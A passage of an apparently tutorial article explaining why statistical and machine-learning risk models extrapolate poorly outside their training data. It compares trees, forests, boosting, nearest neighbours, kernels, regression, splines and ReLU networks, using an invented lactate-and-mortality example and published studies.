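# Why models extrapolate poorly beyond their training range, and what this means for rare patient profiles

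## What it means to leave the training range

Extrapolation is prediction for a case outside the range of the data used to fit a model. It matters in medicine because hospitals use risk models, which are formulas or programs that take a patient's measurements and return a probability, such as the probability of death within 30 days. Developers fit these models to the records of past patients, which cover some kinds of patient far better than others.

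Suppose a hospital fits such a model to the records of patients on its general wards, most of them moderately ill. A woman then arrives in septic shock, a life-threatening fall in blood pressure that follows an infection, and several of her blood values are outside the range in those records. The model still returns a probability for her, because its formula gives an output for any numbers. The screen shows her probability in the same way as that of the man in the next bed, although the records include hundreds of patients similar to him and none similar to her.

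A *feature* is one input measurement of a case, such as age or blood lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues run short of oxygen). The *training range* of a feature is the interval between its lowest and highest values in the training data. The *support* is the region of feature combinations that occur in the population the training data came from. *Thin support* is a region inside the support with very few training cases. Extrapolation, strictly speaking, is prediction for an input outside the support. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) defines it this way, and *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses a close variant.

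Thin support and no support need different remedies. If the hospital sends every patient in shock straight to intensive care, such patients lie outside the support of the ward records, and ten more years of ward records will not add any. Ten more years will help if a few of these patients pass through the wards each year, because the support there is only thin. The support has to be estimated from a finite sample, which Pfister and Bühlmann point out is hard, especially with many features, so it is often unclear which situation applies to a particular patient. The term *rare patient profile* covers both situations and means a patient whose values, or combination of values, have few or no counterparts in the training data.

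### Three boundaries around the data

Modellers cannot observe the support, so they draw a boundary around the sample instead. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) compares several ways of doing this in chemistry. Under international principles in that field, developers of models that predict a compound's properties from its structure should state which compounds the model covers.

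The simplest boundary is a box, which contains every case whose features each fall within their training range. It takes little compute and is easy to explain to a clinician, but it ignores how the features vary together.

In an invented set of ward records, systolic blood pressure runs from 90 to 150 mmHg and heart rate from 60 to 120 beats per minute. The heart speeds up when pressure falls, so the two numbers always add up to between 195 and 225. A new patient has a pressure of 95 and a heart rate of 65, perhaps because he takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. The records contain many patients with his pressure and many with his heart rate, but none with both, since his numbers add up to only 160. This is *hidden extrapolation*, where every feature is within its own range but the combination is new. Checking each feature's range separately would not detect it.

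This patient does lie outside the convex hull, which is the smallest convex region that contains all the training cases. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. It consists of every weighted average of training cases, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. If every training patient has a sum of at least 195, every weighted average of them does too, so a patient with a sum of 160 must lie outside.

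But the hull can still contain empty regions. If a training set consists of young accident victims and elderly patients with pneumonia, a middle-aged patient halfway between the two groups is inside the hull but has no similar cases nearby. A prediction for this patient may well be extrapolation by the strict definition, even though it counts as interpolation by the hull definition. Sahigara and colleagues list the failure to detect such empty regions as a drawback of both the box and the hull. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on mixtures of environmental exposures, also warns that regions inside the hull may have poor support or none.

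A boundary based on density can exclude empty regions in the interior of the training data. The modeller estimates how densely the training cases lie around each point and keeps the densest region that holds, say, 95% of them. This region can have holes and bend inwards. Of the three boundaries, it comes closest to what a clinician would want to know, which is whether the model had enough patients like this one. But somebody has to choose the cut-off, and estimating density takes a lot of data. Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024) validate models of stress in aircraft structures, and note in *Towards certification* that the number of cases needed to cover the feature space grows exponentially with the number of features. Their own example has 26 features. Splitting the range of each feature in half already produces about 67 million cells, and most data sets would leave nearly all of them empty.

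### Why the convex hull makes a poor alarm

When a model uses many features, most patients are unusual on at least one. Suppose there are 100 independent features, and a value counts as ordinary if it falls in the central 99% of the population. The chance that a patient is ordinary on all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of patients fall outside the ordinary range on at least one feature. Correlation between features usually lowers that figure, but if a hospital sent an alert for each such patient, its staff would soon ignore the alerts.

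Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as prediction inside the convex hull of the training cases and extrapolation as prediction outside it. They argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new case almost never falls inside the hull. They rely partly on an older theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull of *N* earlier ones tends to zero if *N* is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to one if *N* is above it. The theorem describes a limit, so it gives only an order of magnitude for any particular *d*. For 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion cases, more than any hospital will ever have.

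Balestriero and colleagues also took measurements on three standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet (both photographs). When they reduced each image to 10 random mixtures of its pixels, between 81% and 89% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20 mixtures the share was 12% to 48%, and with 30 it was 0% to 22%. The test images were ordinary ones from the same collections as the training images.

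With few features, new points are more likely to fall inside the hull. *Predicting Critical Heat Flux with Uncertainty Quantification and Domain Generalization* (2024), an engineering study on boiling in heated channels, found 2,307 of its 2,458 test points inside. A clinical score with five or six inputs is similar, but a model that uses a hundred laboratory values and vital signs is closer to the image case.

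Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate poor performance, because image models perform very well on test cases that lie outside it. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that they drew the hull in the wrong space. Even if a curve winds through a hundred dimensions, a single number gives a point's position along it, and a new point between two old ones on the curve is interpolation. To find a similarly reduced space for a neural network, Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the activity of its last hidden layer, 128 numbers per image, with an autoencoder (a second network that squeezes data through a narrow bottleneck and then rebuilds them). Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the network's accuracy, and in this smaller space the vast majority of test images were inside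 the hull.

The dispute over which of these spaces deserves the word "interpolation" is partly about vocabulary, but a further experiment in the same paper tested what predicts errors. With a bottleneck of 16 numbers, about half of the test images were inside the hull and half outside, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare two possible predictors of error, hull membership and distance to the nearest training image. Distance predicted misclassification well, except in one weak group of networks under some definitions of distance. Hull membership did not predict it reliably. An image inside the hull but far from every training image was at risk of misclassification, while one just outside the hull with close neighbours was usually classified correctly. The evidence covers two small image collections and no patients. Still, both sides of the debate agree that errors do not begin at the edge of the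 hull, and Balestriero and colleagues call for better geometrical definitions.

Nearly every case lies outside the hull, but some are riskier than others because the risk depends on direction as well as distance. A patient can be taller than anyone in the records with little effect on the prediction if height hardly affects the outcome, whereas the same excess in lactate could make the prediction badly wrong. In *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) prove a precise version of this idea for extremely smooth functions, the kind that a power series describes around every point. The error outside the training region can still shrink towards zero as the training set grows, as long as the new cases stay within a larger region. That region extends furthest along the features on which the function depends most weakly, and in some cases the permitted distance grows without limit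 from one feature to the next. Their test problems include the weight of an aircraft wing and the flow of a fluid, and the theory assumes that training inputs are spread evenly over a cube. Patient records are not spread evenly, and nobody can inspect the true risk function to see how smooth it is. The result still shows that the risk of extrapolating depends on assumptions about the function as well as on distance from the data.

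### Many functions fit the same data

Those assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the data, because for any finite set of training cases, infinitely many functions agree across the training range but differ beyond it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² and 4^(x−1). Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and in between they are close enough for moderate noise to hide the difference. At x = 10, the first equals 100 and the second 262,144.

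They also prove a limit on how reliably any analysis of the data can choose between two candidate functions. Suppose the functions differ by a root mean square of ε over the training range, and the data consist of *n* measurements with random noise of standard deviation σ. Any procedure that picks one function from these data will, for at least one of the two possible truths, be right with a probability of at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When √n·ε is small compared with σ, this limit is barely above one half. It also applies to cross-validation, the usual method of choosing between models by holding back part of the data in turn. A larger sample raises the limit unless the two functions coincide throughout the training range, in which case ε is zero and the limit stays at one half.

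Pfister and Bühlmann reach the same point from statistical theory. Outside the support, the data do not determine the average outcome for a given input, and extrapolation is impossible without an extra assumption. They sort the assumptions that researchers make into three groups. A modeller may assume a formula that holds everywhere, such as a straight line. Or the assumption may concern shape: risk never falls as lactate rises, or the curve outside the data is no steeper than it was inside. The last group relies on a mechanism, such as a law of physics, that continues to operate where nobody has measured. Every model that returns an answer outside the support has made some assumption of this sort, often without its developers having noticed, because it came with the choice of method. (A developer can also build one in on purpose by transforming the features, which a later section takes up.)

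Accuracy on a test set doesn't help check the assumption. Developers usually make the test set by holding back a random part of the same records, so it has the same support and the same gaps as the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use *underspecification* to mean that a training procedure could return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Their clearest example is the standard textbook model of an epidemic, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early in the outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, so the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Case counts from those weeks can be used to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately.

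A rate of 0.2 per day, for instance, fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. In the model, the first pair leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak below 5%. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits to the same early data whose peaks are orders of magnitude apart. Their simulation used a model with exactly the right form, and it fit the early data perfectly, but those data could not determine how large the peak would be.

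The team found the same thing in medical data. They built 1,000 genetic scores for pressure inside the eye, which differed only in which variant represented each cluster of closely related genetic variants. All 1,000 did about equally well on British test subjects. On people outside the British group, their accuracy varied much more widely, and a score's rank in the first group only weakly predicted its rank in the second (the rank correlation was 0.135). *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on Leo Breiman's essay "The Two Cultures", recounts the team's experiments and adds that even the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a training run, changed how sensitive clinical risk models were to physicians' behaviour. Similarly, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that AI models with better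 average scores than a physics-based model did worse than it on record-breaking events.

### A worked example with lactate

The following example is invented, and its numbers serve only to make the argument concrete. A hospital has records of patients whose lactate runs evenly from 0.5 to 4 mmol/L. Their risk of death depends on lactate alone. Most risk models add up their evidence on the scale of *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1−p) for a probability p, so the example uses that scale too. The true log-odds of death are

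−4 + 0.1x²

where x is lactate. The developers do not know this and assume a straight line. To keep sampling error out of the picture, let them fit the line by least squares to the true log-odds themselves, which is more than any real developer could do. The best line is

−4.404 + 0.45x.

The function 1/(1+e^(−z)), known as the sigmoid, turns log-odds z back into a probability.

| Lactate (mmol/L) | True risk of death | Risk from the straight line |
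|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 4 (end of the training range) | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| 6 | 40% | 15% |
| 8 | 92% | 31% |

Within the training range, the line is off by at most about 1.4 percentage points, at the upper end. Outside that range, at a lactate of 8, the true risk is 92% but the line gives 31%. A doctor who relied on the model would mistake a patient who will almost certainly die without rescue for one who will probably live.

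A test set from the training range would have to be very large to show that the line is wrong. One common measure of a risk model, the AUROC, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. It depends only on how the model ranks patients. The true curve and the line both rise with lactate, so they rank all patients identically and have the same AUROC on any test set. Comparing predicted with observed death rates is more sensitive, but the gap between the curve and the line is so small in the training range that detecting it takes a great many patients. By a rough calculation, even an analyst who knew both formulas and only had to choose between them would need the outcomes of about 30,000 patients from that range to choose correctly 95% of the time.

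Pfister and Bühlmann propose assuming that a function behaves no more extremely outside the data than inside it. Suppose an analyst knows the true curve perfectly up to a lactate of 4, where its slope lies between 0.1 and 0.8 log-odds per mmol/L, and assumes that the slope stays within those limits. The risk at 8 must then lie between 12% and 69%. This interval is wide but still misses the true risk, because the real curve keeps getting steeper. If the analyst instead applies the assumption to the curvature, which is constant in the data, the result is exactly 92%, the true risk. Both assumptions seem reasonable, and nothing in the records favours the second.

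Data from a larger hospital would not solve the problem either. Another curve could match the true one exactly up to a lactate of 4 and then stay level, so that a patient with a lactate of 8 has a risk of 8.3%. Because the two curves are identical within the training range, data from thirty million patients in that range could not distinguish them any better than data from thirty thousand.

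## Why tree models and other averaging methods go flat

The lactate example ends with two curves, one that keeps rising beyond 4 mmol/L and one that stays level. A decision tree always produces the level curve, however steeply the risk was rising at the edge of the data. Models that combine many trees do the same, and nearest-neighbour methods nearly do. Most of these methods predict by averaging the outcomes of past cases, and there are no cases beyond the edge to average.

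### A single tree

A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether lactate is above 3.5 mmol/L. The training algorithm starts with all cases in one group and looks for the feature and threshold that best separate high outcomes from low ones. It repeats this search within each new group until a stopping rule applies, such as a minimum of 20 cases per group. The final groups are the leaves of the tree. Each leaf stores one number, the average outcome of its training cases or, for a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the fraction who died.

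According to *Decision Trees*, a page in the manual for the popular software library scikit-learn, the candidate thresholds are the midpoints between neighbouring observed values. If the two highest lactates in the records are 3.9 and 4.0, no lactate threshold can be higher than 3.95. A new patient whose other values stay the same therefore ends up in the same leaf with a lactate of 4, 8 or 80, because all three are above every lactate threshold in the tree.

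Suppose the hospital in the lactate example has 7,000 records, or 2,000 per mmol/L, and the tree's last threshold is at 3.5. The outermost leaf then contains 1,000 patients whose true risks range from 5.9% to 8.3%, with an average of 7.0%. Ignoring chance variation, the tree predicts 7% for the woman with a lactate of 8, compared with 31% from the straight line and a true risk of 92%.

The prediction can go flat well before the data end. *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (freerangestats.info, 2016) demonstrates this with simulated data in which the outcome rises by 0.3 for each unit of *x*, and *x* runs to about 100. The tree's last threshold was at 84, and it predicted 31 for everything above that, although the underlying trend reaches 48 at *x* = 150. *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) describes a similar case with a model made of many trees, which estimated a planet's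 size partly from its star's temperature. The estimate was the same for every temperature below 4,500 K, although the training sample went down to 2,560 K.

### Random forests

A random forest is a set of trees whose predictions the model averages. The algorithm grows each tree on a random resample of the cases and usually lets it choose among only some of the features at each split. Since every tree returns an average of training outcomes, the forest does too. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, write its prediction as

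ŷ(x) = w₁(x)·y₁ + w₂(x)·y₂ + … + wₙ(x)·yₙ

where the y's are the training outcomes and the weights are nonnegative and add up to one. A weighted average cannot be higher than the highest of its terms, so a forest cannot predict above the highest training outcome or below the lowest.

They saw the effect in forecasts of corn yields in Iowa. Yields have generally risen over the years, but a forest cannot forecast a record harvest. Some years were also hotter and drier than any in the training data. For 2015, the forest's typical error was slightly more than 10% higher than a linear regression's. The limit also affects benchmark scores. R², a common measure of accuracy, is positive only if a model does better than always guessing the average test answer. If every test answer is above the training range, a forest's R² cannot be positive, because even its highest possible prediction does worse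 than that guess. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran nine tabular methods on a test where nearly every answer was above the range. Only one, a pretrained neural network, had a positive median R².

This limit matters when a hospital predicts length of stay. If no past patient stayed longer than 60 days, no forecast will exceed 60 days. For death, the training outcomes are 0 and 1, so the limit only keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. The prediction stays low in the lactate example because each tree returns the average outcome in its outermost leaf. Three trees with their last thresholds at 3.3, 3.5 and 3.7 have averages of 6.6%, 7.0% and 7.5% in those leaves, so a forest of the three predicts 7.0% for any lactate above 3.7.

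Within the training range, averaging trees with different thresholds smooths out the steps, but less so where cases are sparse. If one patient has a value of 3.2 and the next highest value is 3.8, any tree that has both patients in its resample and splits between them will put the threshold at the midpoint, 3.5. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) points out that thresholds can pile up at such midpoints across the forest, which leaves a visible step in its predictions.

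### Gradient boosting

Gradient boosting also combines trees, but it adds them up instead of averaging them. scikit-learn's *Ensembles* describes the procedure. The model starts from a constant, and each new tree predicts the errors that the earlier trees have left. For a yes-or-no outcome the sum is on the log-odds scale:

F(x) = F₀ + η·[h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h_M(x)]

F₀ is the log-odds of the overall death rate, each h is a small tree, and η is the learning rate, a number such as 0.1 that limits each tree's influence. The sigmoid turns F(x) into a probability. If a patient's other values are fixed, each tree adds the same amount for any lactate value beyond its last lactate threshold, so the sum is constant once lactate is beyond the last threshold in every tree.

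A particle physics experiment shows this. In *Extrapolation and explainability in hadron mass predictions with machine learning*, Yüksel, Bahtiyar and Soydaner (2026) predicted the masses of particles made of quarks from features such as the number of quarks of each type. No training particle had more than one charm quark or more than one bottom quark, the two heavy types in the data. Every threshold on those counts therefore separated zero from one, so the trees treated two heavy quarks of the same type as one. Two boosting programs, XGBoost and LightGBM, had typical errors of about 175 MeV (a unit of mass) on ordinary test particles, but about 1,180 MeV on three particles with two charm quarks. A small neural network did slightly worse on the ordinary particles (198 MeV), but its error on those three was only 168 MeV. Three particles are a small sample, but this is the result we would expect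 from such thresholds. On ten other new particles, which had familiar quark contents but higher energies, the boosted trees and the network did about equally well.

Boosting also goes flat, but it can level off at a value outside the range of training outcomes. Suppose young patients with low lactate stay 2 days, young patients with high lactate stay 10 days, and old patients with low lactate stay 10 days. The records contain no old patients with high lactate. If each tree makes a single split, boosting learns to add 8 days for high lactate and 8 for old age, so it predicts 18 days for an old patient with high lactate, whereas a forest could not predict more than 10. JFlyers00, a user of a forum run by the software company SAS, encountered the same effect below the training range when a boosted model predicted negative values for a quantity that was never negative in the training data.

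### What determines the level at the edge

The level of a tree's flat prediction depends partly on how many cases the outermost leaf contains. A large leaf includes less ill patients from further inside the range, which lowers its average. A small leaf includes only patients near the edge, but its average depends more on chance. If it holds only the 20 patients with the highest lactates, whose true risk is about 8.3%, there is an 18% chance that none of them died. In that case, the tree would predict a risk of 0% for every sicker patient.

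Some developers go further and let a leaf hold a single case, which scikit-learn often recommends for classification. In a forest of such trees with lactate as the only feature, each tree's outermost leaf takes the outcome of the patient with the highest lactate in its resample. A given patient appears in about 63% of resamples, so the patient with the highest lactate in the records determines about 63% of the forest's prediction at the edge. The next two patients determine about 23% and 9%. If all three survived, as they would with a probability of about 77% here, the forest predicts a risk of death of less than 5% for anyone with a lactate of 8.

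Boosting programs add a deliberate pull towards the starting value. In the formula that Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, give for the value of a leaf, a penalty λ appears in the denominator. For a yes-or-no outcome the formula becomes

leaf value = (deaths in the leaf − deaths expected so far) / (V + λ)

where V is the sum of p(1−p) over the patients in the leaf, and p is each patient's current predicted risk. The overall death rate in the example is 3.6%, so the model starts by expecting 36 deaths among the 1,000 patients in the outermost leaf, and about 70 occur. With λ = 1, the penalty reduces the leaf's value only from 0.98 to 0.95. In a leaf of 20 patients with two deaths, it reduces the value from 1.84 to 0.76. The penalty therefore has most effect on small leaves, and the sickest patients in a data set are often in small leaves. Later trees make up part of the shortfall, so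 the final level also depends on when training stops. *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?* (2026) analyses another version of the penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the leaf values and likewise discourages large ones.

To save time, many boosting programs also group each feature's values into bins before they look for thresholds. scikit-learn typically uses 256 bins, and Chen and Guestrin describe a version that takes candidate thresholds from a feature's percentiles. If 7,000 patients are divided equally among 256 bins, about 27 share the top bin, and the model cannot separate them by lactate. If a few lactates are very high, the top bin may run from 9 to 20, and the prediction would be flat across that range even though the records cover it.

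The risk at which a tree's predictions level off also depends on the other features on the path to the leaf. A tree may test blood pressure first and then lactate, with different lactate thresholds on each side, so that predictions level off at one risk for patients with low pressure and at another for patients with normal pressure. Trees are still vulnerable to hidden extrapolation. In the invented ward records of the previous section, every patient with a pressure of 100 or less has a heart rate of at least 95. If a tree puts these patients in one leaf, the man on a beta blocker, with a pressure of 95 and a heart rate of 65, lands there too and receives the average risk of patients with much faster heart rates.

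Even just inside the edge of the training range, an average tends to be too close to the middle, because most of the cases it includes lie on the inner side. *Generalised Boosted Forests* (2021) gives this effect as a likely reason why its uncertainty intervals too often missed the truth for very high and very low values.

### Nearest neighbours and local kernels

A nearest-neighbour model keeps all the training cases and averages the outcomes of the *k* cases closest to the new patient:

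ŷ(x) = (1/k) · (sum of the outcomes of the k cases nearest to x)

For any lactate above 4, a nearest-neighbour model with lactate as its only feature and *k* = 100 averages the same 100 patients at the top of the training range, between 3.95 and 4. Their average risk is 8.2%, so the model predicts about 8% for a lactate of 8. *More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (Bondarenko, 2021) groups nearest neighbours with decision trees as methods that extrapolate poorly.

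With several features, the other measurements also matter less as a patient moves further outside the training range. Suppose the features are on comparable scales. One past patient had a lactate of 4 and differs from the new patient by two units in age, and a second had a lactate of 3 and is the same age as the new patient. If the new patient's lactate is 4, the squared distances are 4 and 1, so the second is closer. If it is 8, they are 16 + 4 = 20 and 25, so the first is closer. A patient whose lactate is far enough above the range is compared only with the past patients who had the highest lactates, whatever their age.

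Kernel methods weight every training case by its similarity to the new one. With a local kernel, this similarity falls to zero as the distance grows. One such method is Gaussian process regression, whose prediction has the form

f(x) = m + a₁·k(x, x₁) + a₂·k(x, x₂) + … + aₙ·k(x, xₙ)

Here m is a baseline, usually the mean of the training outcomes, k is the similarity, and the a's are coefficients that the method calculates from the training data. Far from all the cases, every similarity is close to zero and only the baseline m remains. (Other kernel methods divide by the sum of the similarities, so their weights add up to one. They usually stay near the value at the edge, as nearest neighbours do.)

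In the lactate example, the mean log-odds are −3.39, or a risk of 3.3%. Suppose the similarity of two patients is e^(−d), where d is the difference between their lactates in mmol/L, and the method learns from the true log-odds, as the straight line did. Beyond a lactate of 4 mmol/L, the difference between the prediction and the mean shrinks by a factor of e for each further mmol/L. The table compares this method with the others.

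| Lactate (mmol/L) | True risk | Tree, last leaf from 3.5 to 4 | 100 nearest neighbours | Local kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (end of the training range) | 8.3% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 40% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| 8 | 92% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 3.3% |

How quickly a local kernel returns to the mean depends on how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. Yüksel and colleagues used a kernel of the same type with a longer reach. For particles with two bottom quarks, it predicted an average mass of 4.3 GeV (1 GeV is 1,000 MeV), while physicists expect a value near 10 GeV. The closest training particles had masses of 5.6 to 6.05 GeV, and the training mean was about 2.0 GeV. The pull towards the mean lowered the estimate, although the second bottom quark should have raised it.

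### Ranking among the sickest patients

A flat prediction hides which patients are at higher risk, as well as how high their risk is. Suppose one intensive care bed is free and two patients need it, one with a lactate of 6 and the other with 8. The second patient is twice as far beyond the edge of the records. Their true risks are 40% and 92%, but the tree predicts 7% for both. Among patients beyond the edge who differ only in lactate, the tree's AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

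The hospital cannot fix this by recalibration, which adjusts the scores to match observed death rates. Recalibration could raise the tree's 7% to the average death rate of all patients beyond the edge, but patients with equal scores would still have equal scores. The straight line returned 15% and 31% for these patients. Both are far too low but in the right order, so recalibration could correct them if outcomes for such patients became available. The local kernel does worse than the tree because it reverses the order. Its 3.3% for the patient with a lactate of 8 is about the risk of a patient with a lactate of 2.5, so a nurse working down a list sorted by this score would reach the sickest patient late.

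In a model with many features, other features can still give the two patients different scores, for instance if only one of them has failing kidneys. But the sickest patients tend to be extreme on several measurements at once. Once each of those measurements is past its last threshold, further deterioration in any of them doesn't change the score.

### When a flat answer is safer

In *Difference between linear model and tree-based regressor?*, a post on the scikit-learn mailing list, Grisel (2018) argues that failing to extrapolate can be a benefit because it avoids impossible predictions, such as negative ages or fractions above 100%. This is a good argument for quantities such as length of stay, at least for single trees and forests. It matters less for risk models, since the sigmoid already keeps their output between 0 and 1.

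Flat predictions are also robust to recording errors. If someone types a lactate of 35 instead of 3.5, the tree returns 7%, close to the patient's true risk of 5.9%, while the straight line returns almost 100%. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) gives a related explanation for why boosted trees can outperform neural networks on irregular data. It writes both models in the same mathematical form, so that they differ only in the kernel, which determines how strongly each training case affects a new prediction. A tree's kernel depends only on which cases share a leaf, so a training case's influence cannot grow as the new case moves away.

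Developers can give each leaf a sloping line instead of a constant, but this removes the constant's protection against extreme predictions. Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, warn that such leaves can extrapolate aggressively, especially when they contain few cases.

Whether the flat answer is safer for the woman with a lactate of 8 depends on the true curve. If risk levels off at 8.3% beyond the training range, the tree is wrong by about 1 percentage point and the straight line by 23. If risk keeps rising as in the example, the tree is wrong by 85 points and the line by 61. Choosing between the two models requires medical knowledge about what happens to patients as their lactate rises.

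## How regressions and neural networks continue their last trend

Linear regression, logistic regression and many neural networks continue the slope they have at the edge of the training range instead of going flat. The accuracy of their prediction for the woman with a lactate of 8 therefore depends on whether that slope also holds for patients sicker than any in the records. In a regression, the developer determines how the prediction continues by choosing a formula, while in a neural network it depends on the kind of units and on details of training that the data hardly constrain.

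### Regression and its error formula

A linear regression predicts an outcome as a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. A logistic regression calculates the log-odds the same way, then converts them to a probability with the sigmoid. The straight line in the lactate example, −4.404 + 0.45x, therefore adds 0.45 to the log-odds for each additional mmol/L, whether lactate rises from 1 to 2 or from 7 to 8.

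Regression comes with a formula for the uncertainty of its predictions. Let X be the table of training features, with one row per patient and a column of ones for the constant, and let y be the outcomes. Least squares gives the coefficients (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. If the outcomes scatter independently around the true line with variance σ², the covariance matrix of these coefficients is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. The fitted prediction for a new patient with features x₀ then has the variance

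σ²·x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀

With a single feature, this becomes

σ²·[1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

where x̄ is the mean of the training values. The second term grows with the square of the distance from the mean, because an error in the slope matters more the further the line runs. For lactates that run evenly from 0.5 to 4, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is twice as large at 4 as at the mean, and 5.8 times as large at 8.

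With several features, the formula also gives a higher variance for unusual combinations of values. The blood pressure and heart rate of the man on a beta blocker add up to 160, compared with 195 to 225 in the invented ward records. If every sum in that range is equally common, the variance of his prediction is at least 34 times the variance of the prediction for a patient with average values.

For a logistic regression, a similar formula holds approximately, with σ² replaced by 1 and each patient weighted by p(1−p), where p is the predicted risk. Suppose a logistic regression on the outcomes of 7,000 patients produced the line from the lactate example. At a lactate of 8, the estimated risk would be 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 47%, but the true risk is 92%. The interval misses it because the formula measures how far off the coefficients could be if the true curve were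 a straight line, and leaves out any error from a curve that bends. With a hundred times as many patients, the interval would be about 3 percentage points wide and still far below 92%.

### Polynomials and splines

Modellers who suspect a curved relationship can add powers of a feature to the sum. With a squared term, the regression in the lactate example would have the right shape and, given enough patients, would also predict accurately at a lactate of 8. But with real data nobody knows which powers are right, and each extra power makes predictions less stable beyond the training range.

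Chebyshev polynomials give the largest error a fitted polynomial can make outside the training range if its error within the range never exceeds a certain amount. At a lactate of 8, the error can be 3.3 times that amount for a straight line, 21 times for a quadratic, 132 times for a cubic and about 5,400 times for a polynomial of degree five. A cubic that is off by at most 0.05 log-odds within the range might predict a risk of 7.9% at a lactate of 4 instead of 8.3%, a difference too small to notice. At 8, it could be off by 6.6 log-odds and predict 1.5%, or almost 100%, for a patient whose true risk is 92%.

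A restricted cubic spline lets a regression follow curves in the data without growing faster than a straight line outside their range. The modeller picks a few points along the range, called knots, and fits a separate cubic polynomial between each pair of neighbouring knots so that the pieces join smoothly. Beyond the outermost knots, the curve has to be a straight line.

Modellers often put the outer knots near the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the straight part begins just inside the training range. In the lactate example, a spline with four knots, like the straight line, is fitted by least squares to the true log-odds. Its last knot is at about 3.8, and from there it continues with a slope of 0.70 log-odds per mmol/L. At a lactate of 8 it predicts 59%, which is better than the straight line's 31%, because the straight line's slope is an average over the whole range. The spline's final slope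 depends mostly on the patients near the top of the range, who are usually few in real records.

### Networks made of straight pieces

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function called the activation. A common activation is ReLU, max(0, z), which returns zero when z is negative and z itself when it is positive. With one feature and one hidden layer, each unit contributes a line with a single kink, so the output is a chain of straight pieces. The following small network gives log-odds close to the true lactate curve:

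−4 + 0.1·max(0, x) + 0.2·max(0, x − 1) + 0.2·max(0, x − 2) + 0.2·max(0, x − 3)

The network's slope starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.2 at lactates of 1, 2 and 3. Within the training range, its predictions are off by at most 0.025 log-odds. The slope doesn't change again above 3, so it stays at 0.7, and the network predicts a probability of 60% at a lactate of 8.

A network with more units could have shorter pieces, and its last piece could match the true curve's slope of 0.8 at the edge. Keeping that slope from 4 to 8 gives −2.4 + 4 × 0.8 = 0.8 log-odds, or a risk of 69%.

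| Lactate (mmol/L) | True risk | Straight line | Restricted cubic spline | Small ReLU network | True slope at the edge, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (end of the training range) | 8.3% | 6.9% | 8.2% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 40% | 15% | 26% | 27% | 31% |
| 8 | 92% | 31% | 59% | 60% | 69% |

More data inside the training range does not change how these models extrapolate. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted the function x² between −3 and 3 with small ReLU networks that could have at most 12 kinks. When they increased the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error within the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of kinks used rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from placing the kinks better. Beyond x = 3, a well-fitted network roughly follows the tangent at that point, 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it returns about 27 when the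 true value is 36.

With several features, the pieces are regions of the feature space, and the outermost regions extend forever. If we move away from the data in a straight line, each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off at most once. Deeper layers add more kinks, but only finitely many, so the prediction eventually becomes linear.

### How soon the prediction becomes straight

The last kink could in principle lie far outside the data, in which case the network might follow a curve for some distance. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this is rare. Their first theorem concerns the prediction f at a distance t from the origin in a direction v. (The origin is the point where all features are zero, which is the average patient if the developers subtract the mean from each feature.) Over a further step of length h, the prediction has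 the slope

[f((t + h)·v) − f(t·v)] / h

As t grows, this slope approaches a constant that depends on the training data and the direction. The slope comes within a small margin ε of that constant when t is of the order of 1/ε, so the deviation from a straight line shrinks at a rate of about 1/t.

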